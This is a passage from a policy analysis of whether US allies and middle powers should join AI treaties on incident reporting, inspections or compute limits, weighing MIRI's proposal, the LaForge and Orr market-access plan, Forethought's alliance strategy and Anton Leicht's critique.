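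An ally that joined would have to restrict American AI services at home, and might later have to embargo the country that defends it. Washington would probably resist far milder plans. Brookings thinks the US might use its security relationships, or its powers over semiconductor imports, to discourage middle powers from merely building AI capacity together. A co-author of the proposal has conceded that its first version did not deal with American pressure on individual members. He suggested very heavy penalties for defecting members, but thought the coalition would ultimately depend on governments believing that superintelligence threatened them.

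MIRI's treaty has similar penalties, including sanctions, asset restrictions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). But MIRI expects the United States and China to join early, and most of the treaty's power over non-members depends on that, since American companies design most AI chips. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, and its members included the United States and Europe, the largest producers of the banned chemicals. MIRI's treaty is better suited to Washington changing its position than to allies defying it.

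Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose something much closer to what allies already do. In a Project Syndicate commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, they suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members give developers access to their combined markets only if the developers test their models before release and accept independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and systems for monitoring incidents, and agree on a joint agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

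Under the plan, an ally would have to do without any model whose developer refused the tests, and face American complaints about a trade barrier. Few developers could afford to refuse, because they would lose access to so many large markets. LaForge and Orr say that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call for an international AI agency by late October, but no leader from Japan or South Korea, two of the countries they count on, is known to be among them.

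It is also uncertain how much a market test would change the models. Schwab and colleagues describe two views among researchers. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply more documentation where the law is strict, so European rules have little effect elsewhere. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and separate versions for each market would cost too much, so the strictest large market sets the standard for all. If the first view is right, LaForge and Orr's plan would give allies information without making American models much safer. If the second is right, the plan would do more for safety, and Washington would have more reason to fight it.

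Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and worries that other democracies will be left poor and powerless. It argues that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so they should help and insist in return on the same commercial terms as American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces. They could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, invest heavily in AI companies, and support American foreign policy. Much later, they might demand a way to disable American data centres if Washington broke its promises. They should also demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush other countries.

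Japan or Poland could begin this policy far more easily than they could join a treaty that Washington opposed. Its weak point is that it relies on a threat. Forethought says allies must be willing to turn to China, and even sell it chips and chipmaking equipment, if Washington withholds its best AI, and admits that politicians would not consider this today. Japan would find it especially hard to make such a threat credible while Beijing is pressuring it over Taiwan. The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *Capability club* also warns that deals that leave countries dependent invite coercion. It says the US has used its technological dominance to press even Britain for trade and regulatory concessions. It argues that middle powers should instead share the cost of developing frontier AI.

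### Leicht's case against middle-power governance

Anton Leicht, the policy researcher who doubts that the EU could easily enforce its AI law against frontier developers, thinks trying to shape American AI from abroad is a mistake. He argues first, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, that it does not work. Rules that reach foreign companies had their best chance when few politicians were paying attention and officials could settle the details quietly. Now AI is a political issue, and Washington watches anyone who regulates its companies. He expects that even a Democratic administration would not want Europe to keep regulating them. He also sees no way that an American government would let other countries decide through the UN how it develops AI.

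He also thinks these efforts do harm. Public plans to constrain the United States through treaties have made Washington reject international rules more forcefully, and American safety advocates now have to answer the charge that they are importing European regulation. Abroad, advocates lose influence when they ask a government to use its limited leverage on a global cause.

Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what preventing superintelligence would take, but thinks their plan could never win support because it commits members completely, offers them no way to back out, and rewards the first to defect. He would rather have middle powers defend themselves against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and make sure their economies share in its benefits. A stronger position might one day let them influence AI development too.

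Schwab and colleagues tested part of this critique by mapping the rules of twenty jurisdictions, and found more activity than Leicht's account suggests. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But most of the provisions are not binding, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on their findings. Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers acting individually cannot write binding treaties that constrain frontier developers. They think these countries can still build the machinery a treaty would need, and close gaps in their own laws before agreeing on which capabilities to ban.

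Leicht's argument is strongest against a limits treaty, which would do what he says no American government would allow. It is weaker against a reporting treaty, because Washington has accepted the idea of exchanging incident reports with China, and the EU already requires such reports from American developers. Leicht could reply that such rules survive only because they are not yet burdensome.

Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that access to the best models was the most important thing for a middle power to secure, and Forethought also considers it an ally's first need. A treaty that endangered that access would have to be worth a great deal. But staying out of the treaty may not secure access either. In Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht gives three reasons why American companies and officials may put their own country first: foreign users might copy a model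 by training on its outputs, some might misuse it, and there may not be enough computing power to serve everyone. None of these depends on which treaties an ally has joined. In *Access is Not Safety*, Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) argue for a multinational AI partnership instead, and point to how quickly Europe lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026.

Leicht has since written about a much more ambitious alternative, a frontier AI company that middle powers would build together for $500 billion. He argues that anything less is self-deception. The Substack writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, admires the essay but says it risks becoming a case for doing nothing. The debate over treaties carries the same risk. If the only serious treaty is one that stops superintelligence by embargo, allies will sensibly refuse, and they may neglect smaller agreements they could manage.

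Waiting also has risks. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Forethought likewise expects allies to lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. European armies may need less American help by the mid-2030s, so delay could reduce the military risks of defying Washington but increase the AI-related ones.

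### Four possible futures

How fast dependence grows is uncertain, so Winter-Levy and his two Carnegie colleagues set out four scenarios, which combine fast or slow progress at the frontier with a large or small gap between the best systems and cheaper alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, partly because companies have learned to stop competitors from copying their models. Washington then has the incentive and the ability to keep the best systems to itself. The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

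The gap probably matters more than the speed to an ally deciding on a treaty. A small gap would make losing American models less harmful, but it would also make a treaty harder to enforce, since many developers could build dangerous systems and anyone could download some of them. A large gap would make enforcement easier, because only a few companies would need watching, but losing access to those companies' models would then do an ally serious harm.

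The Carnegie paper recommends that governments unsure which future is coming keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the worst. A treaty with light early duties and a practical right to withdraw would fit that advice. MIRI's treaty would not, because a state that left would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its AI computing clusters and would still face penalties if it raced to build superintelligence.

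### The choices applied to each treaty

The same provision can be nearly harmless in one kind of treaty and ruinous in another.

| Drafting choice | Reporting treaty | Inspection treaty | Limits treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt military uses | Hides some accidents | Closes defence sites to inspectors | Opens a large loophole for training above the cap |
| Allow cooperation with non-members | Hardly needed | Useful for American-run data centres | Lets members supply training that they ban at home |
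| Invite Washington | It could exchange reports before joining | It could observe inspections | Little effect while it opposes limits |
| Add duties in stages | Could serve as the first stage | Allows trial visits first | May delay the cap too long |

If a **limits treaty** covered only training on allies' own soil, most allies would lose little, because few have a frontier developer. But American companies would keep training models at home and sell the results to the treaty's members. To put pressure on those companies, members would have to refuse their services, which is why MIRI and the middle-power proposal both include import restrictions. A Japanese bank or a German ministry would then lose American models it uses every day, and Washington might cut off chips in return. MIRI would offer members access to shared computing clusters as an inducement, but this would be worth much less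 without the United States, because allied clusters mostly run on Nvidia chips.

Drafters could narrow the ban to models trained above the cap after a certain date. Members could then keep the American models they already had, so they would lose little at first by joining. They would lose more with each new generation of models, though, and if Washington never joined, their losses would eventually be as large as under the broader ban.

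An ally could join an **inspection treaty** without giving up American AI, but many of the data centres on its soil belong to American companies. MIRI's version allows inspections on 24 hours' notice when there are credible concerns. American companies might respond by building elsewhere, which would hurt allies that follow Forethought's advice to host data centres for leverage. Members could begin by inspecting supercomputers they own, such as JUPITER in Germany, to show that inspectors can check how much computing power a training run used without seeing the model. They would still have to persuade the American companies to accept inspections afterwards.

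A **reporting treaty** would let American companies keep selling their services, and it could exempt military uses without losing most of its value. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would still have been reportable under such an exemption, because it began in a company's own tests. Allies would have good reason to act together here too, since developers would have less to complain about if they reported to fifteen governments in one format than if they faced fifteen different laws. Allies could also let the United States exchange reports with members without joining, much as it has agreed to do with China.
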